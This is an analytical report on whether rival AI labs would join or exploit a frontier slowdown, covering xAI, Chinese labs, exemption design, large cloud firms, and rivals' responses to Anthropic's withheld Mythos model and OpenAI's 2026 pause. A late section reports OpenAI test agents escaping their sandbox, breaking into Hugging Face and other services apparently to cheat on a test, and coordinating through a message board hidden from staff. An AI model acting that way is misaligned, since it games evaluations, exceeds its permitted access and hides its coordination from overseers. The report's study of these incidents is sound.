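In March 2023 Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He registered xAI the same month and announced it in July. At the launch he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that this didn't seem realistic, so xAI would try to build it well.

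Musk didn't strictly break the terms of the letter, because xAI's first model, which came out that November, was weaker than GPT-4. If every lab had obeyed the letter, OpenAI would have paused while a newcomer used the six months to catch up. Musk may have been sincere about the danger, but the pause he endorsed would have helped his new company. His signature is therefore weak evidence that xAI would accept a pause that put it at a disadvantage.

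Musk's proposal of July 2026 would also require little of xAI. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he wants leading labs to give each other a week or two of early access to new models and to hold a call about safety every few weeks. The government would act only if a company failed to address a flagged problem. Musk wanted the scheme to start immediately.

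Peer review of this kind might delay releases by two weeks, but it wouldn't limit training. It would also suit a follower, which would learn sooner what the leader's next model could do. A reviewer that competes with the lab under review has a motive to exaggerate a flaw, or to overlook one in the hope that the lab will later do the same for it.

Still, it could make a later slowdown easier to sustain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether labs can pace themselves often depends on how long a rival's progress stays hidden, and early access would shorten that time slightly. The calls would build on the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information about threats. xAI wasn't a member in July, so joining would be an easy way for Musk to show he meant it.

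In September, Musk joined Amodei's call for a slowdown, and he signed the White House accord at the end of the month. Neither the call nor the accord obliges xAI to stop when another lab does. In its June framework, xAI (2026) promises to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. Because that promise covers development, it could in principle require a pause, but the section on accepting risks gives no figures for how much risk is acceptable.

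xAI used to give some. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes two limits from August 2025. A model had to lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK, and answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions. The critic who quotes them calls them nearly meaningless, which is fair, but outsiders could at least check them. They can't check a judgement that risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) dropped xAI from fourth place to seventh, with a failing grade, while Meta rose from sixth to fourth.

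SpaceX, which owns xAI, would also lose rent if a long pause led Anthropic and Google to give up the computers they lease from it. This gives it a modest reason not to want its rivals to stop. The rent also provides some income from AI even if Grok never takes the lead.

### DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all publish open-weight models, but their finances differ. Alibaba sells cloud computing, and good models bring customers to its data centres. It wants to quintuple its annual revenue from cloud and AI to $100 billion within five years (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*), which requires growth of about 38% a year. Moonshot is a start-up that sells access to its Kimi models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, which paid for its early research and spared it much of the pressure to earn money.

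None of these businesses needs the best model in the world. A cheap model that is nearly as good can sell well, particularly abroad. In June the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5, and Kahn reports that the British government has since been assessing how much losing American models would harm the country. Customers who already run an open-weight model don't face that risk. If the leading American labs slowed down by holding back releases, some foreign customers would probably switch to Chinese models, even slightly worse ones.

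The Chinese labs also seem to want more than to stay close. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that China couldn't remain a follower forever and should do more original research. In its 2017 AI plan, the government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. These labs would probably like to lead but have too few chips to plan on it. A pause by the American labs would bring the lead within reach of a Chinese one.

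A Chinese slowdown would more likely come from Beijing than from a lab's decision to copy Anthropic. *America First* notes that Beijing has called for international cooperation on governing AI, but that Chinese leaders have also spoken out against "new historical injustices" in the field. They would presumably reject an agreement that fixed China in second place, but they might consider one that offered something in return, such as access to chips. Kahn points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content, so the government is willing to regulate its labs. But those rules don't limit how fast models improve.

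The Chinese labs' safety policies give a leading lab little evidence of whether they would slow down too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a safety policy, including Meta and xAI but no Chinese company. Zhipu did join Meta and xAI in signing voluntary commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul, where it promised not to develop a model whose risks it couldn't keep below a set threshold. DeepSeek wasn't among the original signatories, and it received a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index.

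Open weights would also make it harder to undo the damage if one of these labs passed a paused leader. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Amodei objects to the most capable open models because developers can't revoke or update them after release. If Meta took the lead with a closed model, it could still agree to withdraw it later, but if Moonshot took the lead and published the weights, every other follower would have them the same day and Moonshot could no longer withdraw them.

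### Does a slowdown protect the companies in front?

Followers and their allies often object that a freeze would protect the companies already in front. The best-known statement of the worry behind this objection is Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that 25 organisations, including Microsoft and Meta, published on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies that had signed by early August, including Amazon and, belatedly, OpenAI, but Anthropic didn't sign.

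The letter is about open models and doesn't discuss a pause. The signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" because relying on a few closed models would weaken competition and leave critical technology in too few hands. They also defend distillation as an ordinary technique, though they accept that unlawful copying from closed models is a legitimate concern. Their argument about competition also applies to a freeze, because if nobody may build a stronger model, customers who want the best one can only buy it from the companies that already have it.

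The people who make this argument have interests too. Nvidia sells chips, so it benefits when more companies train or run models. Axios (2026) reports that start-up founders warned at a June event that badly designed rules could let the largest companies dominate the industry. The event's sponsor, the American Innovators Network, later signed the open-weights letter. These interests don't make the argument wrong, just as Anthropic's interests don't make its warnings wrong.

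Whether a slowdown protects the leaders depends on what it limits. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and a rule pauses development at every lab for a year. The leader sells the best model all year without fear of being overtaken, and is still three months ahead at the end. If the rule instead bans only models stronger than the leader's current one, the follower catches up after three months and competes as an equal for the remaining nine. A follower should therefore prefer a cap on capability to a general pause, and a leader that cares only about its market share should prefer the pause.

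Rules with fixed costs can also favour large companies. If testing and paperwork cost $20 million a year, a start-up with $100 million in annual sales would spend a fifth of its revenue on them. Anthropic, whose sales were running at $65 billion a year in August, would spend about 0.03%. David Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic can easily follow.

Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. He said that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with revenue or training costs below a certain level, or apply only to cutting-edge models. Kahn mostly agrees, arguing that large restaurant chains cope with food safety rules more easily than small ones do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. Some people at small labs evidently don't see pacing as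 a trap either, since staff at Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026).

Amodei's reply works better for start-ups than for the followers most likely to overtake Anthropic. Meta and SpaceX are far too large for an exemption based on revenue, and they spend too much on training for one based on cost. Only an exemption for less capable models would help them. Amodei has also called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which would burden many of the labs trying to catch up. In his essay, Zuckerberg defends the practice on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

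### How an exemption changes a follower's choice

Exemptions can define the frontier in several ways, and each gives trailing labs a different reason to change their plans. California's frontier AI law combines two of these definitions, reserving its heaviest duties for developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Who is exempt | Effect on a follower |
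|---|---|
| Companies with low revenue | None on Meta or xAI, but a small lab could pass the frontier and remain exempt |
| Models that took little computing power to train | A reason to copy, since distillation gives more capability for the same computing power |
| Models below a fixed level of capability | A reason to stop just short of that level, or to go well past it |
| Models less capable than the current best | A reason to catch up with the leader but not pass it |

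Exemptions based on revenue and computing power have the worst gaps. A lab that gives its models away may earn very little while working close to the frontier. If copying lets a follower match a leader's model with a third of the computing power, the rule can cover the leader's model but exempt the follower's.

If a rule applies only to models at least as capable as the current best, a follower that stays three months behind is always exempt. If the leader stops, the follower catches up three months later and loses its exemption. Companies can foresee this, which may be one reason Meta opposes rules that wouldn't yet apply to it. An earlier version of Meta's own framework had a similar exemption, applying its safety process only to models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones.

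A follower nearing a fixed limit has to decide whether crossing it is worth the cost. Suppose that any model above the limit costs its developer 6 a month in testing and delays, and that each month of extra capability adds 2 a month to its income. A model one month past the limit earns 4 a month less than one just below it, and crossing is profitable only if the new model is more than three months past the limit. These numbers are invented, but any large cost that starts at a single point has the same effect. The follower waits just below the limit until it can release a model well past it, and the public then gets several months of new capabilities at once.

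Waiting and then making one large jump in capability would be worse for safety than a series of small steps, because each small step gives testers a chance to find problems before the next. Duties that start light and increase with capability would remove most of the reason to wait and then jump. Applying those duties during development would also help, since a rule that covers only releases lets a lab build the stronger model in private.

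A speed limit that applies only at the frontier avoids much of this trouble. Suppose it holds the leader to half speed while a follower three months behind continues at full speed. The follower catches up after six months, and from then on the limit applies to both. The frontier moves at half speed throughout, so the public still gets the full delay despite the exemption. The leader loses its lead, which is hard to reconcile with the charge that such rules protect incumbents.

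The pattern is the same as in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, except that their equilibrium depends on the follower choosing restraint once it has caught up with the leader. A rule that applies to the follower would make that restraint mandatory.

American law would reach Meta and xAI, but it would reach a Chinese lab only through the lab's business in the United States. The lab could give up that business and still publish its weights from a server in China. An exemption for open models just below the frontier has a related weakness even for American companies, because somebody else can download such a model and train it past the limit. The signatories of the open-weights letter concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

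## What would large firms with other priorities do?

Microsoft, Amazon and Apple probably wouldn't race to the frontier just because the leading labs had stopped. They can buy the models they need, and a reckless model could damage their main businesses. But they could help trailing labs race by renting them computers and selling the labs' models. Microsoft could also continue from near the point where OpenAI stopped, because it has rights to OpenAI's technology.

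### Why buying is usually enough

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, thinks current models are already good enough for much everyday office work. His example in *The Two Frontiers of Intelligence* (Nadella, 2026) is a system for processing trade claims that the consumer goods company Unilever built with Microsoft. The team started with a frontier model, wrote a test and collected data, then tuned open-weight models until they did about as well at a fraction of the cost. Trade claims don't get harder when a better model comes out. Microsoft sells the tools for this kind of work, so Nadella had reason to pick a flattering case. Still, if many customers resemble Unilever, a pause at the frontier would hurt Microsoft little, and it would have little to gain from advancing the frontier itself.

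Amazon earns money from other companies' models through Bedrock, a service that sells access to models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reports that customers spent more on Bedrock in the second quarter of 2026 than in all earlier quarters combined. If Anthropic stopped and Meta overtook it, Amazon could sell more of Meta's models and keep its customers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that cloud companies profit from the demand for computing whichever lab's model wins.

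Apple relies on buying more than the other two do. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini would be the basis for the next generation of Apple's models, including a new version of Siri. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. Amazon, by comparison, expects capital spending of $220 billion in 2026, though much of that goes on computers it rents to others.

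These firms also have more to lose from a scandal than a lab like xAI does. Microsoft's Azure cloud business has passed $100 billion in revenue, and companies pay for more than 30 million seats of its office assistant, Copilot, according to Open Magazine's *Microsoft’s AI strategy*. A model that broke into a customer's systems could put some of that business at risk. A firm that sold another lab's model would still face this risk, but that lab would take much of the blame.

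### What they own of the leading labs

Siegler, writing in August, noted that Microsoft and Amazon are both large investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

| | Latest models of its own | Main outside suppliers | Money in OpenAI and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Seven MAI models (June 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic | About 27% of OpenAI (October 2025); up to $5 billion promised to Anthropic (November 2025) |
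| Amazon | Ergo, an open-weight model (December 2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI | $33 billion for Anthropic (June 2026); up to $50 billion promised to OpenAI (February 2026) |
| Apple | Models built on Gemini | Google | None known |

OpenAI has raised a lot of money since October 2025, which has probably reduced Microsoft's percentage stake. The figure for Amazon's investment in Anthropic comes from Stan's *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Those shares are now worth far more than Amazon paid. Quartr's *Amazon (AMZN) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) lists a gain of $53.4 billion on them in a single quarter, nearly twice Amazon's operating income.

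Owning part of a lab gives a firm less reason to overtake it. Suppose Microsoft still owned 27% of OpenAI, and a new Microsoft model took customers worth $100 million from OpenAI. Microsoft would lose $27 million on its shares, for a net gain of $73 million. Meta would gain the full $100 million if it took the same customers.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI restrains it only while no other company is about to take those customers. If Meta is going to win them anyway, Microsoft loses the $27 million whatever it does, so winning them itself is worth the full $100 million. The stake might therefore stop Microsoft from being the first to pass a paused OpenAI, but it wouldn't stop Microsoft from doing so once another lab had started to.

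Investors in a lab usually don't want it to pause. Amazon and Microsoft own shares in leading labs and also rent computers to them, so a long pause could reduce both the value of those shares and the rental income. A leading lab that wanted to pause might have to persuade these two companies before it persuaded any rival.

### Microsoft's two messages

In June, Nadella told Stratechery that Microsoft was at its worst "when we do things out of envy" (*An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*). He called the Zune, Microsoft's failed answer to the iPod, a great device but said the world hadn't needed it from Microsoft. He wants Microsoft to provide a platform where every company can train AI on its own knowledge, instead of betting on one model.

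Yet Microsoft had just released seven models of its own. Nadella said they were already competitive at the frontier, though few outside accounts place them there. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has been more ambitious. In November 2025 he set up a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", very capable AI that stays under human control and serves people. A few months later he told the Financial Times that Microsoft wanted to be self-sufficient, with its own models at the frontier.

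Suleyman had described a different strategy in April 2025, when Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still restricted what it could build. He told CNBC that Microsoft aimed to stay three to six months behind the leaders because that was cheaper. A company with this strategy would have nothing left to follow within six months of the leaders stopping. But Microsoft may have chosen it only because its contract left it little choice, and its new contract, from October 2025, lets it pursue the most advanced AI alone.

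Suleyman also told Bloomberg in December 2025 that Microsoft wouldn't continue developing a system that might escape human control. In its safety policy from February of that year, Microsoft likewise promises to pause if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. In both cases Microsoft judges the danger itself, and neither promise depends on what other labs do. Nadella wrote in December 2026 that the debate about pacing the frontier was the right one to have, but he didn't offer to slow anything down.

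### Amazon's narrower bet

In June 2026, Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's work on AI models and chips, admitted that its models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding work. Stan reports that DeSantis hoped Amazon's models would be among the leaders within a year.

Six weeks later, Amazon had cut the number of models it was working on but had not given up on the frontier. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Amazon Winds Down Most Flagship AI Models in Strategy Overhaul* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that Amazon had begun to phase out most of its main Nova models, including Omni, which it had launched less than a year before. According to 李's *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型*, a Chinese account of the same report, the company had also closed its AGI Lab, a research group less than two years old. Amazon was moving engineers and computing power to a single team, under the roboticist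 Pieter Abbeel, that was building a new flagship model.

Two days after that report, an analyst on Amazon's investor call asked chief executive Andy Jassy whether the company needed a leading model of its own, PYMNTS's *Amazon Puts AI Agents to Work as Sales Top $200 Billion* reports. Jassy said Amazon could have a "wildly successful business" without one, because no single model would dominate, but that the company would keep pursuing one.

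The result so far is Ergo, a model with 1.1 trillion parameters that Amazon unveiled at its annual conference in the first week of December. Customers can download and modify it. *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) quotes the analyst Mike Gualtieri, who thinks Ergo keeps Amazon "in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone". Amazon presents it as an alternative to the popular Chinese models. If it is about as good as those, it is probably four to nine months behind the frontier. It could be further behind, because Amazon chose the tests it published, and DeepSeek's lag looked much shorter on the tests DeepSeek chose than on those CAISI chose.

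Jassy and Nadella were explaining to customers and investors why their companies didn't need to lead. They made their remarks before OpenAI paused part of its work in August, so they weren't responding to a slowdown. Both might describe the frontier differently if their companies had a chance of reaching it.

### What could draw them in

Fear of depending on a supplier is the motive these companies talk about most. In an essay quoted in *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (Battelle, 2026), Microsoft's Satya Nadella warned against every company "ceding value to a few models". Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology last until 2032. If OpenAI paused development for two years, Microsoft would get little new technology for a good part of the remaining period, and would still need a replacement when the rights expired.

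If the leader pauses, a large firm also has more reason to build its own model instead of licensing one. Suppose a firm pays $3 billion a year for the leader's model and could build an equal one for $6 billion. If the leader releases a better model every four months, the firm's own model saves only $1 billion in fees before it is out of date. If the leader pauses for three years, the same model saves $9 billion. With these invented numbers, building pays if the firm expects the pause to last more than two years. For a three-year pause, the leader could prevent this by cutting its price below $2 billion a year. A firm that builds for this reason only needs to match the leader, so it becomes another competitor without advancing the frontier.

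Amazon and Microsoft also have reason to build models because they design their own AI chips. Nadella told Stratechery that it makes no sense to design chips without also building a model, because the two have to suit each other. Both firms would still have this reason during any pause, but an ordinary model would be enough for this purpose.

Amazon and Microsoft don't yet have much idle data-centre capacity to tempt them into training more models of their own. Jassy expects demand to exceed Amazon's capacity through 2027 and calls the demand already in place for 2028 "striking", according to Millward (2026), in *Amazon Q2 Earnings*. Nadella said Microsoft was turning away neolabs, the newer AI start-ups, because it had no room for them. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training and gave up some of the computers they rent, Microsoft could rent that capacity to those start-ups the same month.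 It would earn the rent without having to build a leading model, so the capacity would probably go to other labs before Microsoft's own models.

The most serious of these possibilities is that Microsoft would continue OpenAI's work. A company that starts from scratch needs years to reach the frontier, but Nadella says Microsoft has "all the OpenAI IP" and uses it to improve its own models through a form of distillation. If OpenAI stopped training, Microsoft would still have those rights, the computers and permission to continue alone. It might lack enough people who know how to run the largest training runs, but it could try to hire them from OpenAI. A pause at OpenAI may therefore not stop the work unless Microsoft also agrees to pause.

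### Google's "code red" in reverse

Google was once a cautious firm with other priorities. By 2022 it had built chatbots but was reluctant to release them, and its executives told staff that a company of its size risked more from wrong answers than a start-up did. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Within weeks, Google's management declared a "code red" because people might start asking a chatbot instead of searching. Early in 2023 Google planned faster safety reviews and what an internal presentation called a "recalibrated" level of risk. It announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release.

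Microsoft had put OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine, and Nadella said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google's executives had been right about the risk to its reputation, but instead of slowing down again, they merged Google's two main AI research groups in April.

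This episode shows how quickly a rival's move can overcome a large firm's caution, but a rival's pause probably wouldn't fully restore it. A leader that pauses spares other firms the pressure of its next product, but its existing products still compete with theirs. If OpenAI had stopped all training in January 2023, ChatGPT would still have been taking users from search, which Google feared, and Google would still have needed to respond. A pause also wouldn't have restored Google's old safety reviews or separated its research groups again.

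Still, a slowdown would help these firms somewhat by sparing them the next shock. Amazon faces questions about its own frontier model because other companies keep releasing better ones. If every leading lab stopped, analysts would have less reason to ask, and CEO Andy Jassy's position would be easier to defend.

The situation would be quite different if only some of the leaders stopped. Google competes with Microsoft and Amazon in cloud computing and sells Gemini mainly through its own cloud. If OpenAI and Anthropic paused and Google didn't, Microsoft and Amazon would be selling models that fell further behind Google's every month. They would then be roughly where Google was in December 2022, with an existing business under threat and plenty of money to defend it. Apple wouldn't have this problem, because Google is its supplier.

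### Restraint or reserve?

All three firms have chosen, for now, not to spend what a serious attempt at the lead would cost. They could still make that attempt, but catching up would take time. About three years passed after ChatGPT's release before people began to worry that Google was pulling away from everyone else. Meta, which hired aggressively, needed a little over a year to get within three months of the leaders. Amazon or Apple could not catch up during a pause of a few months, but they could during a pause of two or three years.

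Microsoft could act sooner because of its rights to OpenAI's work, and other labs can rent computers from Microsoft and Amazon almost immediately. So a leader planning a short pause should worry more about which labs these firms will supply with computers than about what the firms will build themselves.

Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has accepted even the voluntary controls that the leading labs agreed to in September. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the other companies settled the accord, but that their companies didn't sign it. The two companies may not have thought of themselves as frontier developers. They could come to see themselves that way if the leaders stopped for long enough, but the accord's outside audits wouldn't apply to either company unless it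 signed.

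## What did rivals do when labs held back in 2026?

Other labs kept releasing models at about their existing pace when Anthropic withheld its strongest model in April, and again when OpenAI halted part of its training in the summer. None of them publicly gave the leader's restraint as a reason for speeding up or slowing down. But both episodes lasted only weeks, and most of the models released in that time were probably well into development when the episodes began.

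### Anthropic withholds Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Anthropic wouldn't offer the model to the public. Instead, eleven launch partners and more than 40 other organisations could use it to repair software before attackers had a similar model.

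When Anthropic announced that it was holding back Mythos, it didn't say it was slowing its research, and the announcement didn't bar its own staff from using Mythos to build the next model. It released Claude Opus 4.7 within about two weeks and Opus 4.8 by early June.

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class to everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the safeguards that Anthropic thought made this possible. Separate AI systems check each request, and requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation go to the weaker Opus 4.8. This rerouting affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

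Some of that delay came at the White House's request. By about the start of May, it had asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Officials worried about the model's hacking ability and feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers and the government at once.

| Company | What it did between 7 April and June 2026 | Pace |
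|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Restricted Mythos Preview (7 April); released Opus 4.7 (April), Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 (9 June) | Held back one model for nine weeks |
| OpenAI | Released GPT-5.5 (23 April); offered GPT-5.5-Cyber to selected defenders (about 1 May) | Continued |
| Google | Released Gemini 3.5 Flash (mid-May); promised the larger 3.5 Pro for June | Continued |
| Meta | Released Muse Spark (8 April) | Continued |
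| xAI | Released Grok 4.3 Beta (17 April) | Continued |
| DeepSeek | Released V4 (late April) | Continued |
| Moonshot | Released Kimi K2.6 (April) | Continued |
| Microsoft | Revised its contract with OpenAI (late April); released seven MAI models (June) | Continued |
| Amazon | Announced that it would sell OpenAI's models (late April) | No known change |

Rivals' releases can't have been a rush to exploit Anthropic's absence, although their dates make them look like one. Meta released Muse Spark a day after the Mythos announcement, too soon to have built it in response. The Grok release was an update to an existing model, and *Grok 5*, an article on the site Stork.AI, describes it as almost unannounced. OpenAI gave nearly 200 partners early access to GPT-5.5 before launching it 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman,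 2026) links the six-week gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 to fierce competition for business customers, which had begun well before Mythos.

No lab in the table is known to have kept a finished model off the market in April because Anthropic had. This is weak evidence of how rivals respond when a leader holds back, because their models were probably less dangerous. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5's hacking ability "High", one level below the "Critical" rating that triggers its strictest rules. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) also calls for the opposite policy, "democratized model access", so that as many defenders as possible can use strong models. However, OpenAI kept the versions with the fewest restrictions on hacking for people it had vetted.

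The restriction affected some rivals more than others. Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, so they could use Mythos for defensive work while the public couldn't. Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs weren't partners. The restriction also kept the model's answers away from labs that might have distilled them, at least until June. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5, as the American agencies allege, the new safeguard against distillation didn't prevent it.

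### Did Anthropic pay for its caution?

For nine weeks, Anthropic withheld from most customers a model that it said beat every other on a range of coding tests. When the restriction began, its best public model ranked third on Artificial Analysis' index. Fable 5 entered the index in first place in June, according to *Behold Mythos!*, published by DeepLearning.AI.

Anthropic's investors didn't seem worried. They valued the company at $965 billion in May, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). OpenAI, which was releasing its models more freely, had missed its internal targets for revenue and new users, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Transformer. The announcement may even have helped Anthropic, since saying that a model is too dangerous to sell can be effective advertising for it.

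Anthropic may also have given up few sales by waiting, because it probably couldn't have served many more customers. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens after users' free credits ran out, while Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. Even in June, Anthropic planned to include Fable in its ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, then remove it until the company had more capacity. A lab with plenty of spare chips would have lost more sales by waiting.

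Three days after the June release, the government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, then restored general access to Fable 5 at the end of the month. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026), published on 10 July, still ranked Fable 5 first, one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A leader could evidently withdraw its model for two and a half weeks without losing its rank, at least when the model was new.

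### OpenAI's agents break out

OpenAI slowed down after an accident in July, when AI agents it was testing on hacking tasks escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents also broke into four other services, which OpenAI hasn't named. For months the agents had been cooperating through notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. The company took a week to discover the break-in.

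OpenAI then held back much more than a release:

- In July, immediately after the incident, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models meant for release.
- On 7 August, it announced that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, its next model. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules.
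- On 18 August, it disclosed the two-week pause. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many tasks involving Astra.
- On 28 August, it restarted the large run.
- On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating and said Astra was nearly ready. It released the model, as GPT-6 Astra, within days.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) treats even an unconfirmed finding as grounds for stricter controls. Forlini writes that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. Smaller training runs, other research and work on products continued during the pause.

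| Company | What it did between July and early September 2026 | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some training (July and August); released Astra some weeks late (early September) | Slowed |
| Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5 (between 10 July and 5 August) and Fable 5.1 (1 September) | Continued |
| Google | Released Gemini 3.6 Flash (July), 3.7 Flash (August) and 3.8 Flash (2 September); missed its June date for 3.5 Pro | Faster with small models, late with its largest |
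| Meta | Released Muse Spark 1.1 (9 July), 1.2 (5 August) and 1.3 (2 September) | Continued at a faster pace set by July |
| xAI | Released Grok 4.5 (8 July) and 4.6 (12 August) | Continued, perhaps faster |
| DeepSeek | No major release known | Unclear |
| Moonshot | Released Kimi K3 (July) | Continued |
| Microsoft | No major release known | Unclear |
| Amazon | Began phasing out most Nova models to concentrate on one flagship (late July) | Narrowed its work |

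Anthropic came closest to answering OpenAI directly. On 14 August, a week after the Astra announcement, it published a 186-page report saying that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards described there. This was a reversal, since Anthropic had usually been the more cautious of the two in public (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during tests, though in that case the testers had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on the day OpenAI explained Astra's delay, according to the date in mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

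Google's flagship model was late in 2026, apparently because it performed worse than Google wanted. Google had told customers in *Gemini 3.5* to expect 3.5 Pro in June, but the model still wasn't out in early September. 9to5Google's *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance* relays a Bloomberg report that Google had changed the training data to improve the model's programming, with disappointing results. Google also discarded several internal versions because they weren't enough of an improvement over the smaller Flash models, according to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026). Google is the easiest case to misread, because counting only flagship releases could suggest that it had slowed down alongside OpenAI.

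Google's managers wanted to go faster. Co-founder Sergey Brin joined a team set up to improve Gemini's programming and told staff that this was a step towards AI that improves itself. Android Authority reports that some employees worried that Anthropic and OpenAI were pulling ahead. So the fact that Google didn't release a flagship model that summer is no evidence that a leading lab will hold back when another does.

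### Did Meta and xAI speed up?

Meta released its first two Muse Spark models 92 days apart, and the next two at intervals of 27 and 28 days. This acceleration began before OpenAI announced that it was holding back work on Astra, as the third model came out two days before the announcement. On 9 July, *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) already described Meta's attempt to catch up as accelerating.

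Scores are a better test than release dates. On the scale Artificial Analysis used in September, Muse Spark 1.1 scores 53, version 1.2 scores 57 and the generally available version of 1.3 scores 61. Meta gained four points in the four weeks before 5 August and another four in the four weeks after. If OpenAI's slowdown made Meta hurry, the effect hadn't reached its models by the start of September.

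Meta also launched a programming agent in August, as TechCentral.ie reports, and a personal assistant called Muse on 8 September. The assistant wasn't a hasty response to events in July, as the title of Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) shows.

xAI released Grok 4.6 only five weeks after Grok 4.5. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) attributes part of the improvement to a longer training run on data that another AI had generated. A modest update like this can be ready in weeks, so xAI could in principle have hurried it out when OpenAI's troubles became public. There is no sign that it did, and xAI had its own reasons for haste, having just become part of a listed company.

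Larger models take far longer. According to *What Is Grok 5?* (Anna, 2026), a post on the website of the software vendor CometAPI, xAI confirmed in January that Grok 5 was in training. In August, Musk still planned to release it by the end of the year. Nothing in this suggests a slowdown, but when a model takes this long, a decision to speed up would hardly be visible within a month.

### What the slowdown cost OpenAI

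On 10 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was eight points ahead of Meta's best model and five ahead of xAI's. By 2 September, it was level with xAI's Grok 4.6 and the generally available version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and one point behind Meta's strongest version. OpenAI had fallen from second place among the labs to third.

Some of that would have happened anyway. Followers usually gain on a leader between its releases, and Meta had closed half of the eight-point gap by 5 August. But *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the incident and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks". Without that delay, OpenAI would probably have had a much stronger model on the market when Meta announced that it had caught up. The delay helped Meta's launch but didn't give Meta a lasting lead, since Astra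 followed within days.

The slowdown also had direct computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used another $4 million to $15 million worth of computing. The investigation's cost is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but the extra computing for monitoring puts it at a permanent disadvantage to any lab that monitors less.

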